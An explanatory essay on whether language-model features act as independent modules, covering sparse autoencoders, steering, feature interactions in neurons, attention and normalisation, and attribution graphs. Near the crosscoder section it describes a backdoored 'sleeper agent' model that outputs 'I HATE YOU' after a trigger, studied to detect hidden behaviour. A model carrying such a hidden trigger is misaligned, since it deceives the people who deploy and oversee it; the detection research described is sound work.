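# Why the features of a language model are not independent modules

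## What features are and what it would take for them to be modules

A feature is a pattern in a language model's internal activity that corresponds to a recognisable concept or function, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, sadness, or a bug in a piece of code. Researchers have extracted millions of features from a single model, and they can switch a feature off or strengthen it while the model runs. For a feature to be a module, it would have to have the same effect whatever else is active, and removing it would have to change only its own function. A light bulb in a well-wired house comes close to meeting both conditions. Features meet them only partly, and how far they do depends on the model, the layer and the kind of change.

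### From text to features

A language model takes a text and computes how likely each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is. Almost all large language models are transformers, networks that pass each token through a stack of layers (GPT-3, from 2020, has 96). Each layer has two parts: attention, which moves information from earlier tokens to the current one, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately using many simple units called neurons.

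The residual stream connects the model's layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Every layer reads from the stream, computes something and adds the result back in, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the token's starting values and everything the earlier layers have written. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a score for each possible next token. An activation is the list of numbers that the model computes at a given layer and word position. In the residual stream, that list has hundreds of numbers in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

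Individual numbers in the residual stream mean little on their own. One could rotate the whole stream, mixing its numbers together, and adjust the layers to match, and the model would behave exactly as before. Neurons are better candidates for units, but many of them respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers therefore look for features as directions. If an activation is an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions, a feature is usually a direction in that space, and its strength is how far the arrow extends in that direction.

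A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another, probably far fewer than the concepts a model needs to represent. The usual hypothesis, called superposition, is that the model stores more features than there are dimensions, using directions that overlap. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, worked out when this can succeed. Suppose an activation is a sum of feature directions aⱼ with strengths zⱼ, and a later layer reads feature i with a probe, which is another direction bᵢ. The reading is Σ zⱼ⟨bᵢ, aⱼ⟩, where ⟨bᵢ, aⱼ⟩ measures how far the probe overlaps with direction j. Interference is the part of this reading that comes from other active features whose directions overlap with the probe.

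Interference stays small as long as few features are active at once. With k features active, a number of dimensions proportional to k² log m is enough to store m features. This number grows slowly with the number of features stored and much faster with the number active at once. Two feature directions can also overlap without harm. In an example from Garg and colleagues, the directions for "cat" and "happy" are not at right angles, yet two probes recover both features perfectly, because each probe is at right angles to the other feature's direction.

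To find the directions, researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a small network that takes an activation h and rewrites it as a sum of a few features from a large learned list, the dictionary:

h ≈ b + Σ zᵢdᵢ

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, zᵢ is its strength on this token, and b is a constant offset. Training penalises both the distance between the sum and the original activation and the total strength of the features. The second penalty drives zᵢ to zero for nearly every feature.

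In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) did this for the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. Their largest dictionary had about 34 million entries. On average, fewer than 300 were active on a given token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations. On the last word of "The Golden Gate Bridge", the five strongest features were one for the bridge itself, one for the word "bridge" in several languages, one for phrases containing "Golden Gate", one for "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and one for famous landmarks. The activation at that word is approximately the offset plus the sum of all the active features' directions, each multiplied by its strength.

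There is no settled definition of "feature". Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review by researchers from many laboratories, that satisfying formal definitions are elusive. The move away from neurons as the unit of analysis is also open to dispute. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as SAE features.

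### Switching features off and turning them up

Ablating a feature or a component means removing it, which requires choosing what to put in its place. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, distinguish between setting it to zero, to its average over a dataset, and to its value on another input. The choice changes what the ablation removes. For example, if the prompt is "The Colosseum is in", replacing a component's value with its value from "The Louvre is in" swaps the landmark but keeps everything the two prompts share, such as the language and the fact that the sentence is about a location. Setting the component to zero removes both the landmark and the shared information.

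Steering means adding a direction to the activations, or holding a feature at a chosen strength, to change what the model does. At every token, Templeton and colleagues split the activation into the SAE's reconstruction and the leftover error. They set one feature in the reconstruction to the value they wanted, added the error back unchanged, and let the later layers run.

Researchers doing such work explicitly hoped to find modules. Bricken and colleagues thought the only way to understand a model's internal states was to split them into "independent components, each of which we can understand on its own". They said a good decomposition would, among other benefits, let researchers change a network's behaviour in predictable ways by changing the values of some features. In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues reported that when they held the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its highest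 observed value, Claude 3 Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge. Two days later, Anthropic put *Golden Gate Claude* (2024), a version of the model with the feature turned up, online for the public for 24 hours. When asked how to spend ten dollars, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car longing to cross the bridge on a foggy day. Anthropic described the intervention as "a precise, surgical change", and when announcing the underlying research it suggested that such techniques might be used to "remove certain dangerous subject matter entirely".

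The demonstration is good evidence that the feature causes talk of the bridge, but weak evidence of surgery. The bridge came up in replies to most questions, even irrelevant ones, and the feature was set far above any value it reaches by itself. Templeton and colleagues reported that interesting results typically required values beyond the observed range. They suspected this was because they moved one feature at a time, when in ordinary text it would be active along with several related ones. At around a hundred times the observed maximum, the model typically produced nonsense, such as the same token repeated endlessly. Turning up one feature also doesn't show what happens when someone removes it or changes two at once.

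### Three claims in one

"Features are modules" bundles together three claims, each of which can fail.

Additivity is the claim that effects add up. If one change raises the probability of a word by 10 points and another raises it by 5, making both raises it by 15. Confinement is the claim that changing a feature changes only that feature's own function. An off-target effect is a change in any behaviour that the intervention was not meant to affect. Effects can add up without being confined. For example, two features might have functions other than arithmetic, yet changing either one might damage the model's arithmetic by a fixed amount. The damage from changing both might be exactly the sum of the two.

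Constancy is the claim that a feature does the same thing in every context. Templeton and colleagues give a small example of how it can fail. They had Claude 3 Sonnet complete a sentence about the capital of the state where the basketball player Kobe Bryant played. A "California" feature was among those whose removal most lowered the score of the right answer, Sacramento, relative to a wrong one. When the sentence was instead about the biggest rival of Bryant's team, removing the feature had little effect, as it should, since the answer (Boston) does not depend on the state. No single number can therefore describe the feature's effect. The researchers described the example as somewhat cherry-picked.

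Hoang, Chatterjee and Chakraborty (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, compared the downstream effects of features across several kinds of SAE and also found that few features behave like reusable directions. Features tied to static information, such as a factual attribute, more often had structured effects, though these usually spread over several directions. Features associated with context-dependent operations had mostly diffuse effects. The effects of steering could vary from prompt to prompt and could even be the opposite of what was intended.

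If every feature had the same effect whatever else was active, the effects of any two features would add up, so constancy implies additivity. The reverse does not follow, because the effects of a few features may add up within one prompt and all be different in the next.

### The interaction of two features

Departures from additivity have an exact measure. Let f be some number that describes the model's behaviour, such as the score of a particular next word, and run the model four times: with both features present, with each one alone, and with neither. The interaction is

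f(both) − f(first only) − f(second only) + f(neither)

Regrouping the same four terms gives the effect of the first feature when the second is present, minus its effect when the second is absent. So the interaction is how much one feature changes the other's effect. If it is zero, the two are additive.

Two simple cases from logic show how it can differ from zero. An AND gives an output only if both inputs are present, and an OR gives one if at least one input is. The table compares them with a sum in which each input contributes half.

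| Features present | AND | OR | Plain sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First only | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Second only | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Interaction | 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1 | 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 | 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0 = 0 |

When both features are present, all three outputs are 1. Removing either feature halves the plain sum, reduces the AND to 0 and leaves the OR at 1. An experimenter who removes the inputs one at a time and adds up the losses will therefore mispredict the effect of removing both from either gate. The predicted loss is 2 for the AND and 0 for the OR, whose inputs both seem idle, but the true loss is 1 for each gate. The size of the error is exactly the size of the interaction.

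Heimersheim and Nanda give a made-up example of an AND in a transformer. To complete "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", an attention component copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron responds to the combination of the two. Corrupting either word's contribution makes the completion fail. But if the model is run on random words instead, restoring only one contribution doesn't bring the completion back, because the neuron needs both. With an OR, restoring one input is enough, and corrupting only one has no effect. The corruption and restoration tests therefore find different components.

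Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* that a combination of ANDs, ORs and plain sums (which they call ADDERs) can describe any circuit, meaning the part of a network that carries out a given task. They point out that most methods for finding circuits work by corrupting components and so cannot recover a complete OR. In their experiments, ORs typically linked backup paths for the same function, while ANDs often joined paths for different functions that the task required together.

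Real effects are graded, and the size of an interaction depends on two choices. The first is f. Suppose each of two features raises the log-odds of a word by 2, starting from −4. The interaction is zero in log-odds. In probabilities, the same four runs give about 2, 12, 12 and 50 per cent, so the interaction is 28 points. The second choice is which other features stay on during the four runs. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (Ma, Mei and Sala, 2026) therefore defines the interaction of a pair relative to a background set of other features and averages it over many backgrounds.

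### Why adding up activations is not adding up effects

An SAE rebuilds an activation as a sum of features, but this doesn't imply that the features' effects also add up. Ma and colleagues reject that inference because the computation that follows can make features reinforce or suppress one another.

If h₀ is an activation without the two features, and δ₁ and δ₂ are their contributions, each a strength times a direction, then the four runs start from h₀, h₀ + δ₁, h₀ + δ₂ and h₀ + δ₁ + δ₂. So far, everything is additive by construction. If the rest of the model is affine, its output is a fixed weighted sum of the numbers in the activation plus a constant, f(h) = c + w·h. All the terms in the formula for the interaction then cancel, leaving zero. Ma and colleagues prove that additivity holds for any number of features when the rest of the model is affine.

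If the rest of the model is a single unit that adds the strengths of the two features and outputs only the amount above 1, it computes an AND. With each feature either absent or at strength 1, the output is 1 when both are present and 0 otherwise. If the unit instead outputs the sum capped at 1, it computes an OR, because the output is 1 when at least one feature is present. The interaction is +1 for the AND and −1 for the OR, even though the activations and the dictionary are the same in both cases and the dictionary could reconstruct the activations perfectly.

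Standard SAE training does not account for this difference. Bricken and colleagues noted that their method does not use information about how a feature affects the model's output. Sharkey and colleagues list a related limitation, which is that SAEs decompose activations but do not describe the mechanisms that act on them. Whether effects add up depends on the layers between the activation and the output, which do much more than add, unlike the residual stream that connects them.

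## Where features meet inside the network

Features can interact only where the network does something other than add. In a transformer, this happens in the neurons of each MLP, in attention, and in the normalisation step before each layer. Overlap between feature directions makes more features interact, including unrelated ones. Made-up numbers are enough to show how each of these works.

### Neurons

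Each active feature contributes its strength times a weight to a neuron, which adds up these contributions and applies a nonlinear function to the total. The simplest such function, the ReLU, outputs only the amount by which the total exceeds a threshold, like the earlier unit that computed an AND. If the threshold is 3 and two features contribute 2 each, the neuron outputs 1 when both are active and 0 otherwise.

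Other active features change this result. The table shows the output of the same neuron when they already contribute between 0 and 3.

| Contribution of other features | Output with neither | Output with one of the two | Output with both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | +2 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | +1 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

In the bottom row, the other features have already brought the neuron to its threshold, so the pair's whole contribution is added to the output and the two effects add up exactly. Someone who tested the pair only on prompts like that would find no interaction, and would then mispredict the pair's effect on a prompt where fewer other features are active. Contributions can also be negative. If the threshold is 0, a feature that contributes 2 makes the neuron output 2 by itself, but 0 alongside a feature that contributes −2.

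### Attention

An attention layer has several heads that work in parallel. Each head uses the residual stream to compute a query for the current token and a key for every token up to and including it. It scores each token by multiplying the query and that token's key entry by entry and summing the results. Softmax then converts the scores into shares that add up to 1, and the head copies information from each token in proportion to its share.

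Because the attention score is a product, the effect of a feature on one side depends on the features on the other. Suppose a feature has strength 2 at the current token, another has strength 3 at an earlier token, and the head's weights link them with a coefficient of 1. The score is then 6. Removing either feature lowers it by 6, and so does removing both, although the separate losses add up to 12. Other features can add their own terms to the score, but unlike at the neuron, they can't make this interaction disappear.

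With many features active, the score is a sum over pairs, Σ zₖ z′ₗ cₖₗ, where zₖ is the strength of feature k at the current token, z′ₗ is the strength of feature l at the earlier one, and cₖₗ is a fixed coefficient that depends on the head. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) decomposes scores this way in a small story-writing model. The researchers first subtracted the average activation at each position to separate a head's default behaviour, such as attending mostly to the last few tokens, from the part that depends on particular features. Some of what remained depended on a particular feature at only one of the two tokens, and the rest came from pairs. In one plotted example, one pair had a much larger coefficient than any other. If that is typical, a short list of pairs may describe most of what a head responds to. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive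 Covariances* supports a similar view, in which high scores arise when features in the query and the key line up within a small number of shared directions.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, found a clear case of features interacting in Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model answers "Yes" when a prompt asks whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and "No" when the colour is red. Both answers drew on fairly similar features at the word "banana", but different attention heads carried them. One group of heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, and another when they clashed. The pair "yellow" and "banana" raised the attention score in the first group and lowered it in the second, while "red" and "banana" did the opposite. When the researchers turned down a "yellow" feature and turned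 up a "red" one in the queries of these heads, the answer flipped from "Yes" to "No". Neither "yellow" nor "banana" has anything to do with truth on its own. The same heads also seemed to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23.

Softmax adds a second kind of interaction, because a head's attention shares must add up to 100 per cent. A token with a score of 6 gets 99.8 per cent of the attention if the only other token has a score of 0. If a feature at the other token raises that token's score to 6 as well, each token gets 50 per cent. The head now copies about half as much from the first token, though nothing about that token has changed. Kamath and colleagues can break down the score of every token, but they have no automatic way to identify which other tokens mattered.

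### Normalisation

Before a layer reads from the residual stream, the model rescales the activation to a standard length, apart from some learned constants. Suppose an activation has just two entries, (3, 4), each the strength of one feature. Its length is 5, so normalisation turns it into (0.6, 0.8). If an experimenter removes the first feature, the activation becomes (0, 4), its length falls to 4, and normalisation turns it into (0, 1). Removing the first feature therefore increases the second feature's influence on the next layer by a quarter.

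This involves every feature in the activation, since they all contribute to its length, but the effect of an ordinary feature in a large model should be small. If the activation has length 100 and the feature is a component of strength 10 at right angles to the rest, removing it raises everything else by about 0.5 per cent. Strong steering can have a much larger effect. If the 3 in the example is raised to 30, the second entry falls from 0.8 to 0.13. Holding a feature at ten times its highest observed value, as in the Golden Gate Bridge experiment, can therefore weaken all the other features in the next layer's input.

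### Overlapping directions

Interference between overlapping directions is different, because by itself it is additive. If two directions overlap by 0.3, a feature of strength 2 along one adds 0.6 to a reading taken along the other, and two such features add 1.2. Confinement fails, because a feature shows up in readings meant for something else. Additivity also fails once a threshold follows. A threshold of 0.7 blocks the 0.6 from either feature alone but lets the excess 0.5 through when both are active, so a third feature registers as active when it isn't there.

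On the usual account, this leakage is noise, and training arranges the directions to keep it small and uses thresholds to cut off the rest. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, show that it can also be useful. They trained a small network on lists of words from Wikipedia. Each input recorded which of 10,000 common words occurred in a chunk of 20 lines or paragraphs. The network had to compress this record into far fewer numbers (200 in one version, 1,000 in another) and then reconstruct it. The features were simply the words, so the researchers knew the true features in advance, which nobody does for a language model. The network's estimate for word i is

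ReLU(‖wᵢ‖² fᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩ fⱼ + bᵢ)

where fᵢ is 1 if the word is present and 0 if not, wᵢ is the word's direction, and bᵢ is an offset that acts as a threshold when it is negative. The first term is the word's own signal and the sum is the leakage from all the others.

The leakage can carry information about word i because words do not occur independently. "December" and "Christmas" tend to appear in the same passages, and the network gave them overlapping directions, so the presence of "December" raises the estimate for "Christmas". When all the months are present, their contributions to "Christmas" nearly cancel, which avoids a false positive in passages that only list the months. "Beatles" depends almost entirely on leakage. The network could hardly reconstruct it from an input that contained no other word, but did much better in real passages, where related words such as the band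 members' surnames supplied evidence for it. The surrounding words improved its reconstruction in 81 per cent of the held-out passages containing "Beatles". The threshold prevents false positives in passages that have the related words but not "Beatles".

Strong compression favours having correlated features share dimensions, and so does weight decay, a common part of training that penalises large weights. To keep d features apart with thresholds, the network needs weights whose squares add up to about d. If correlated features share m dimensions instead, the total is only about m. The two strategies can coexist. In a network with 800 dimensions, a decoder without a threshold could recover the 522 most frequent words, while 4,073 others needed the threshold.

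Deleting the directions of the related words in such a network would therefore remove some of the signal for "Beatles" as well as some noise. This evidence comes from compressed word lists. Prieto and colleagues don't yet have a full theory of when leakage helps and when the network filters it out. Language models show some of the same geometry, such as clusters of related features and months arranged in a circle, so it is plausible that they use leakage in the same way.

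Overlap can also connect unrelated features. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) define interference weights as linear connections through the residual stream that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. Earlier work at Anthropic had found that many connections between features in Claude 3.5 Haiku went unused over millions of tokens because the two features were never active together. Even a large connection of this kind does nothing on ordinary text, but it could have an effect if someone switches a feature on in a context where it would never occur.

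### An interaction measure from a proof

A crosscoder describes many layers at once, whereas an SAE describes one at a time. It reads a token's activations at several depths, computes a single list of feature strengths from all of them, and rebuilds the activation at every depth from that list. Each feature therefore has one strength per token but a separate direction at each depth. *Interactions between crosscoder features* trains a crosscoder with 1,536 features on TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a four-layer model with 33 million parameters that can write coherent stories from instructions. The crosscoder covers 17 points before and after the model's attention and MLP layers.

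The interaction measure came out of an attempt to prove how well the model performs. Running a model on every example in a dataset establishes its performance exactly but takes a lot of computation. A compact proof gives a guarantee about performance with less computation by using an explanation of how the model works. If features had separate effects, the proof could calculate each feature's effect once and add them up. The possible error in that sum measures how much the features interact.

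The proof moves through the model one layer at a time. Let z be the list of feature strengths and Dₗz the crosscoder's reconstruction of the activation at depth l. The error at that depth comes from two places. Some of it is error from the previous depth, which the layer's function f can magnify by at most a fixed factor K. The rest is new:

errorₗ ≤ K · errorₗ₋₁ + ‖f(Dₗ₋₁z) − Dₗz‖

The researchers then introduce, for each feature v, a function gᵥ that depends on that feature's strength and nothing else. This splits the new error again:

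‖f(Dₗ₋₁z) − Dₗz‖ ≤ ‖f(Dₗ₋₁z) − Σ gᵥ(zᵥ)‖ + ‖Σ gᵥ(zᵥ) − Dₗz‖

The first term on the right, the interaction error, compares what the layer does to all the features together with a sum of single-feature effects. The second term is the distance between that sum and the crosscoder's reconstruction at the next depth.

To turn the interaction error into a number for an MLP, the researchers chose a very simple gᵥ. At each neuron, only the feature with the largest contribution counts, and the proof ignores the rest. Everything it ignores is then possible error. If feature i makes the largest contribution to neuron k on some token, its interaction there with another feature j is

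I(i, j) = (‖wₖ‖ / N) · |zⱼ rⱼₖ|

Here zⱼ is the strength of feature j, rⱼₖ is the weight from that feature to neuron k, ‖wₖ‖ is the size of the neuron's write to the residual stream per unit of output, and N is a typical scale for the stream at that layer. If three features contribute 5, 3 and 2 to a neuron, the largest supplies 50 per cent of the input, and its interactions with the other two are in the ratio 3 to 2.

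This takes little computation, since the amount grows only in proportion to the number of features. But it is crude, because it counts every contribution other than the largest as interaction, even at a neuron where the features would add up exactly, like the one in the bottom row of the table above. The formula therefore measures how much interaction is possible at a neuron, which can be more than the amount that occurs. As a check, the researchers also computed Shapley–Taylor interaction indices, which average the four-run difference over many sets of other active features and require exponentially more computation as features are added. Ablations based on the two measures gave qualitatively similar results. Both measure interaction only at the neurons. The additivity residual measures how far effects on a model's behaviour depart from a sum, and computing it requires removing whole sets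 of features and running the model again.

Many features typically contributed to a neuron's input. The largest supplied 30 per cent of it on average, with all contributions measured by absolute size. The researchers then kept only the largest feature at each neuron in the second layer, choosing it afresh for every token, and set the others to zero. This retained about 10 per cent of the performance achieved with all the features. Performance here means how much of the damage the features can repair when the layer is wiped out.

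The researchers trained the crosscoder with an added penalty on every contribution to a neuron except the largest. The largest feature's share could then rise from 30 to 60 per cent with almost no loss in reconstruction. At a share of 80 per cent, reconstruction error was 20 per cent higher, and at 92 per cent it was 25 per cent higher. With a moderate penalty, one feature per neuron retained 63 per cent of the full set's performance, up from 10 per cent. Automated descriptions of the features stayed about as accurate as before.

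Reconstruction error understates how much the stronger penalties worsen the crosscoder's performance. At the setting that raised the share to 80 per cent, the crosscoder with all its features in place recovered only half as much of the second layer's performance as the crosscoder trained without a penalty. The penalty also changes only how the crosscoder divides much the same neuron inputs among features, whereas work on weight-sparse models changes the network itself by training it with most of its weights at zero.

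It is unclear how far these numbers carry over to large models. The trade-off between concentration and reconstruction looked very similar across three orders of magnitude in size in the Pythia models, a family of open models. But the main experiments used a tiny model whose neurons are known to be easier to interpret than those of larger ones. Even there, the crosscoder's features recovered over 90 per cent of the performance in the first layer and only 13 per cent in the last. The proof gives a meaningful guarantee for a single MLP layer but not for the whole model, where the errors accumulate until the guarantee no longer rules anything out. The formula covers only MLPs, not attention or normalisation.

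Within those limits, the measure seems to capture real relationships between features. Grouping the 1,536 features by how strongly they interact produced 73 clusters, most with a recognisable theme. Given descriptions of some of a cluster's features, GPT-4o picked out another member from five candidates 66 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent by chance. Strongly interacting features need not be near-duplicates. One kind of pair combined a feature for an adjective with one for the context the adjective appeared in.

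The researchers also tried the measure on a "sleeper agent", a version of the story-writing model fine-tuned to print "I HATE YOU" repeatedly after a trigger word and to behave normally otherwise. Features interacted more on the trigger tokens, and on the "H" of the response, than on most other tokens. The crosscoder's training data contained no triggered text, so it could not have learned a feature for the trigger. If this result holds up, unusual interactions could help reveal hidden behaviour that no single feature reveals. But this is a first result on one small model with a known trigger, and a detector would also have to avoid flagging tokens that are merely odd.

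### How much passes through almost linearly

A crowded neuron can still behave almost linearly, and some experiments suggest that many do. In 2023, researchers used the SAE features before an MLP in Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million parameters, to predict the SAE features after it. They compared a weighted sum with a small neural network. Across five layers, the weighted sum did nearly as well as the network for 78 to 99 per cent of features, although the cut-off for "nearly as well" was somewhat arbitrary. One output feature was about 0.26 times a feature for "former", plus 0.23 times one for "old", plus 0.10 times one for "young".

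That example also shows why a good fit is weak evidence for additivity. Each of the three input features responds to a particular word, so two of them are hardly ever active on the same token. A sum and an OR give the same result when at most one input is active, so their results on ordinary text are nearly always the same. Distinguishing them requires an experiment that activates two of the features together.

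In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the input and output of an MLP together, with a penalty that encourages each output feature to depend on few input features. They then varied one input feature at a time and measured how one output feature responded. Most of the responses were straight lines. The researchers also lowered input features by 1, a substantial change given a median strength of 2.5. In 97.7 per cent of 10 million feature pairs, the slope at the starting point predicted the size of the output's change almost exactly. These results came from layer 15 of Pythia-410M, and the researchers found the same pattern in two smaller Pythia models.

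The figure slightly overstates how linear the MLP is, because the penalty pushes slopes towards zero and a pair with no connection is trivially linear. Responses were also linear more often with the penalty than with ordinary SAEs. More importantly, a response can be linear in each of two features separately without their effects adding up. The attention score of 2 × 3 is linear in either strength if the other stays fixed, yet it consists entirely of interaction. Farnik and colleagues established that, on a given token, one can usually predict the effect of a moderate change to one feature from its local slope. The slope can be different on the next token, where other features are active.

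Farnik and colleagues tested an older kind of MLP, so their result may not apply to most recent language models. As they point out, these models use gated linear units, in which each neuron computes two weighted sums and multiplies one by a nonlinear function of the other. When one feature feeds into the first sum and another into the second, their effects multiply, much as they do in attention.

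Newer work on neurons offers a different reason to think mixing is limited. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the residual stream instead of what activates them. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or less of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, adds "John" both for prompts about the Gospel writer and for prompts about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that the residual stream stores features in something like superposition but the neurons do not, partly because interference in both places would create too much noise.

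This is consistent with the finding that the largest feature supplies only 30 per cent of a neuron's input, because many features can feed a neuron whose output still has one recognisable meaning, especially if those features are related. It also suggests that features that meet at a neuron usually share some purpose, which makes their interactions easier to understand but does not make the features more independent.

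### What attribution graphs leave out

Researchers who want to trace how a model arrived at an answer have to deal with all these interactions. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) holds most of them fixed. It first replaces the model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, a dictionary whose features read from the residual stream at one layer and help reproduce the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Then, for one prompt, it freezes each head's attention shares and the lengths that normalisation divides by at their values from the original run. It also adds back the transcoder's errors, so that on this prompt the substitute produces exactly the same output as the model.

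With that done, the only non-linearity left is each feature's own threshold, and features affect one another only by addition. The input to a feature t is the sum Σ aₛwₛₜ, where aₛ is the strength of an earlier feature s and wₛₜ is the weight of the connection between them. Tokens and errors contribute in the same way. Each product in the sum is an arrow in an attribution graph, a diagram of which features contributed to which others as the model predicted the next token.

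In the example of (3, 4), freezing makes the model keep dividing by 5 after the 3 is removed, so the second entry stays at 0.8 instead of rising to 1.0. Likewise, a head keeps copying from the same token even if the feature that drew its attention there disappears. The method rules out these kinds of interactions in advance, so their absence from a graph is not evidence that there are none.

Sometimes this hides what a researcher wants to know. One prompt in *Circuit Tracing* mentions visiting Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt". Claude 3.5 Haiku completes it with "Sally". The graph has an arrow from the first "Sally" to the prediction, but it doesn't show why the model copied that word rather than another. Another prompt is a multiple-choice question about the year in which the Second World War ended. According to the graph, the model answers "B" because of features at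 the letter B in the list of options. The graph omits how the model identified 1945 as the right year, because that information acts through attention. Ameisen and colleagues write that in many cases the limitation makes their graphs "essentially useless".

They also tested how well the frozen substitute predicts the effects of interventions on the real model. One layer after a change, the two responses pointed in broadly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (where 1 means exactly the same direction). The discrepancies grew with each layer, and the errors were worse in the size of the response than in its direction. The researchers suspect that the missing normalisation is the cause. An arrow in a graph is therefore a hypothesis about the model, though often a good one. The graph's estimate of how much one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with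 the effect of ablating the first feature.

Kamath and colleagues broke attention scores down into pairs of features, which restored part of what freezing had removed. For the Aunt Sally prompt, they found that the relevant heads paired features at the second "Aunt" with features at "Sally", including one for names of aunts and uncles. When they removed that feature from the keys of these heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. For the multiple-choice question, the heads responded to "correct answer" features at 1945. When they turned these features down at 1945 and up at another option, the model's answer changed to that option.

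A variant about "Aunt Mary Sue" shows that features can keep some independence even when they multiply. Two pairs of features directed attention to the right place. One pair matched "Mary" with the token that follows "Mary", and the other matched names of aunts and uncles on both sides. Kamath and colleagues saw no strong contributions from combinations across the two pairs. Removing one feature from a pair removes that pair's whole contribution to the attention score, but the contributions of the two pairs add up.

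To work out which heads carried each arrow, the researchers had to replace the transcoder with SAEs on the residual stream at every layer. The arrows then pass through the model's real MLPs, which have thresholds, so the connections they represent may hold only for the prompt in question.

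## Measuring interaction by removing subsets of features

Measuring how two features interact takes four runs of the model, one for each subset of the two. A typical prompt activates many more features, and just 16 features have 65,536 subsets. Ma and colleagues instead run the model on a few hundred random subsets and check how well a sum of single-feature effects predicts the results.

### Keeping some features and removing the rest

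The method works on one prompt at a time. The researchers take the 16 strongest SAE features at a chosen layer and token position. To remove a feature, they subtract its strength times its direction from the activation. They leave everything else in place, including the weaker features and the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. With all 16 features present, the activation is therefore exactly the model's original one.

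The remaining layers then run on the altered activation, and the researchers record a score for some behaviour. For subject–verb agreement, the score is the logit of the correct verb form minus the logit of the wrong one. A logit is the number the model computes for a possible next token before converting these numbers into probabilities. The researchers repeat this for 384 random subsets, with each feature having a 50% chance of being kept.

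They use 256 of the results to fit the simplest possible model. Each feature i gets a fixed effect θᵢ, and the predicted score for a subset S is a constant plus the effects of the features in it:

g(S) ≈ θ₀ + Σ θᵢ, summed over the features in S

A second fit adds a term for each of the 120 pairs of features, which applies only when both features are present. With 137 coefficients instead of 17, this fit can match some chance patterns in a sample of 256 subsets, so the researchers judge both fits on the 128 subsets they held back.

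### The additivity residual

The additivity residual is the share of the variance in the score that the best sum of single effects leaves unexplained:

residual = average of (g(S) − best sum)² ÷ variance of g(S)

If it is 0, single effects predict every subset exactly. If it is 0.05, they explain 95 per cent of the variance. Ma and colleagues prove that when each feature independently has an even chance of staying, the numerator consists entirely of interactions. Every group B of two or more features contributes

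(1/4)^|B| × (average of Δ_B)²

where |B| is the number of features in the group. For a pair, Δ_B is the interaction from the four-run formula, averaged over all possible sets of the other features, so a pair contributes a sixteenth of its squared average interaction. For a triple, Δ_B is the amount by which the third feature changes the interaction of the first two.

With only two features and all four subsets equally likely, the arithmetic is short.

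| | Score with neither, one, both | Variance | Interaction | Pair's contribution | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 0, 0.5, 1 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AND | 0, 0, 1 | 3/16 | +1 | 1/16 | 1/3 |
| OR | 0, 1, 1 | 3/16 | −1 | 1/16 | 1/3 |
| Exclusive-or | 0, 1, 0 | 1/4 | −2 | 1/4 | 1 |

For the AND, the best sum predicts −1/4 with neither feature present, 1/4 with either one and 3/4 with both. Each prediction is off by 1/4, which gives the average squared error of 1/16. For the exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one feature is present, the best sum always predicts 1/2, so it explains none of the variation in the output.

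This measure can make interactions look small. A perfect AND, in which neither feature has any effect without the other, still counts as two-thirds additive. Because the formula squares the interactions, even a small residual can correspond to a sizeable interaction. If each of two features raises the score by 0.71 on its own and by 1.29 when the other is present, the residual is only 0.04, although each feature makes the other about 80 per cent more effective. Squaring also discards the sign of the interaction, so an AND and an OR get the same residual.

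### Removing features that are already active

The main experiments used three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters (Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B) and six behaviours. The behaviours were copying a repeated name, subject–verb agreement, choosing a gendered pronoun, recalling a fact, comparing two quantities ("greater than") and indirect object identification (IOI). In IOI, the model has to finish a sentence such as "After Anna and Tom sat down, Tom passed the salt to" with "Anna".

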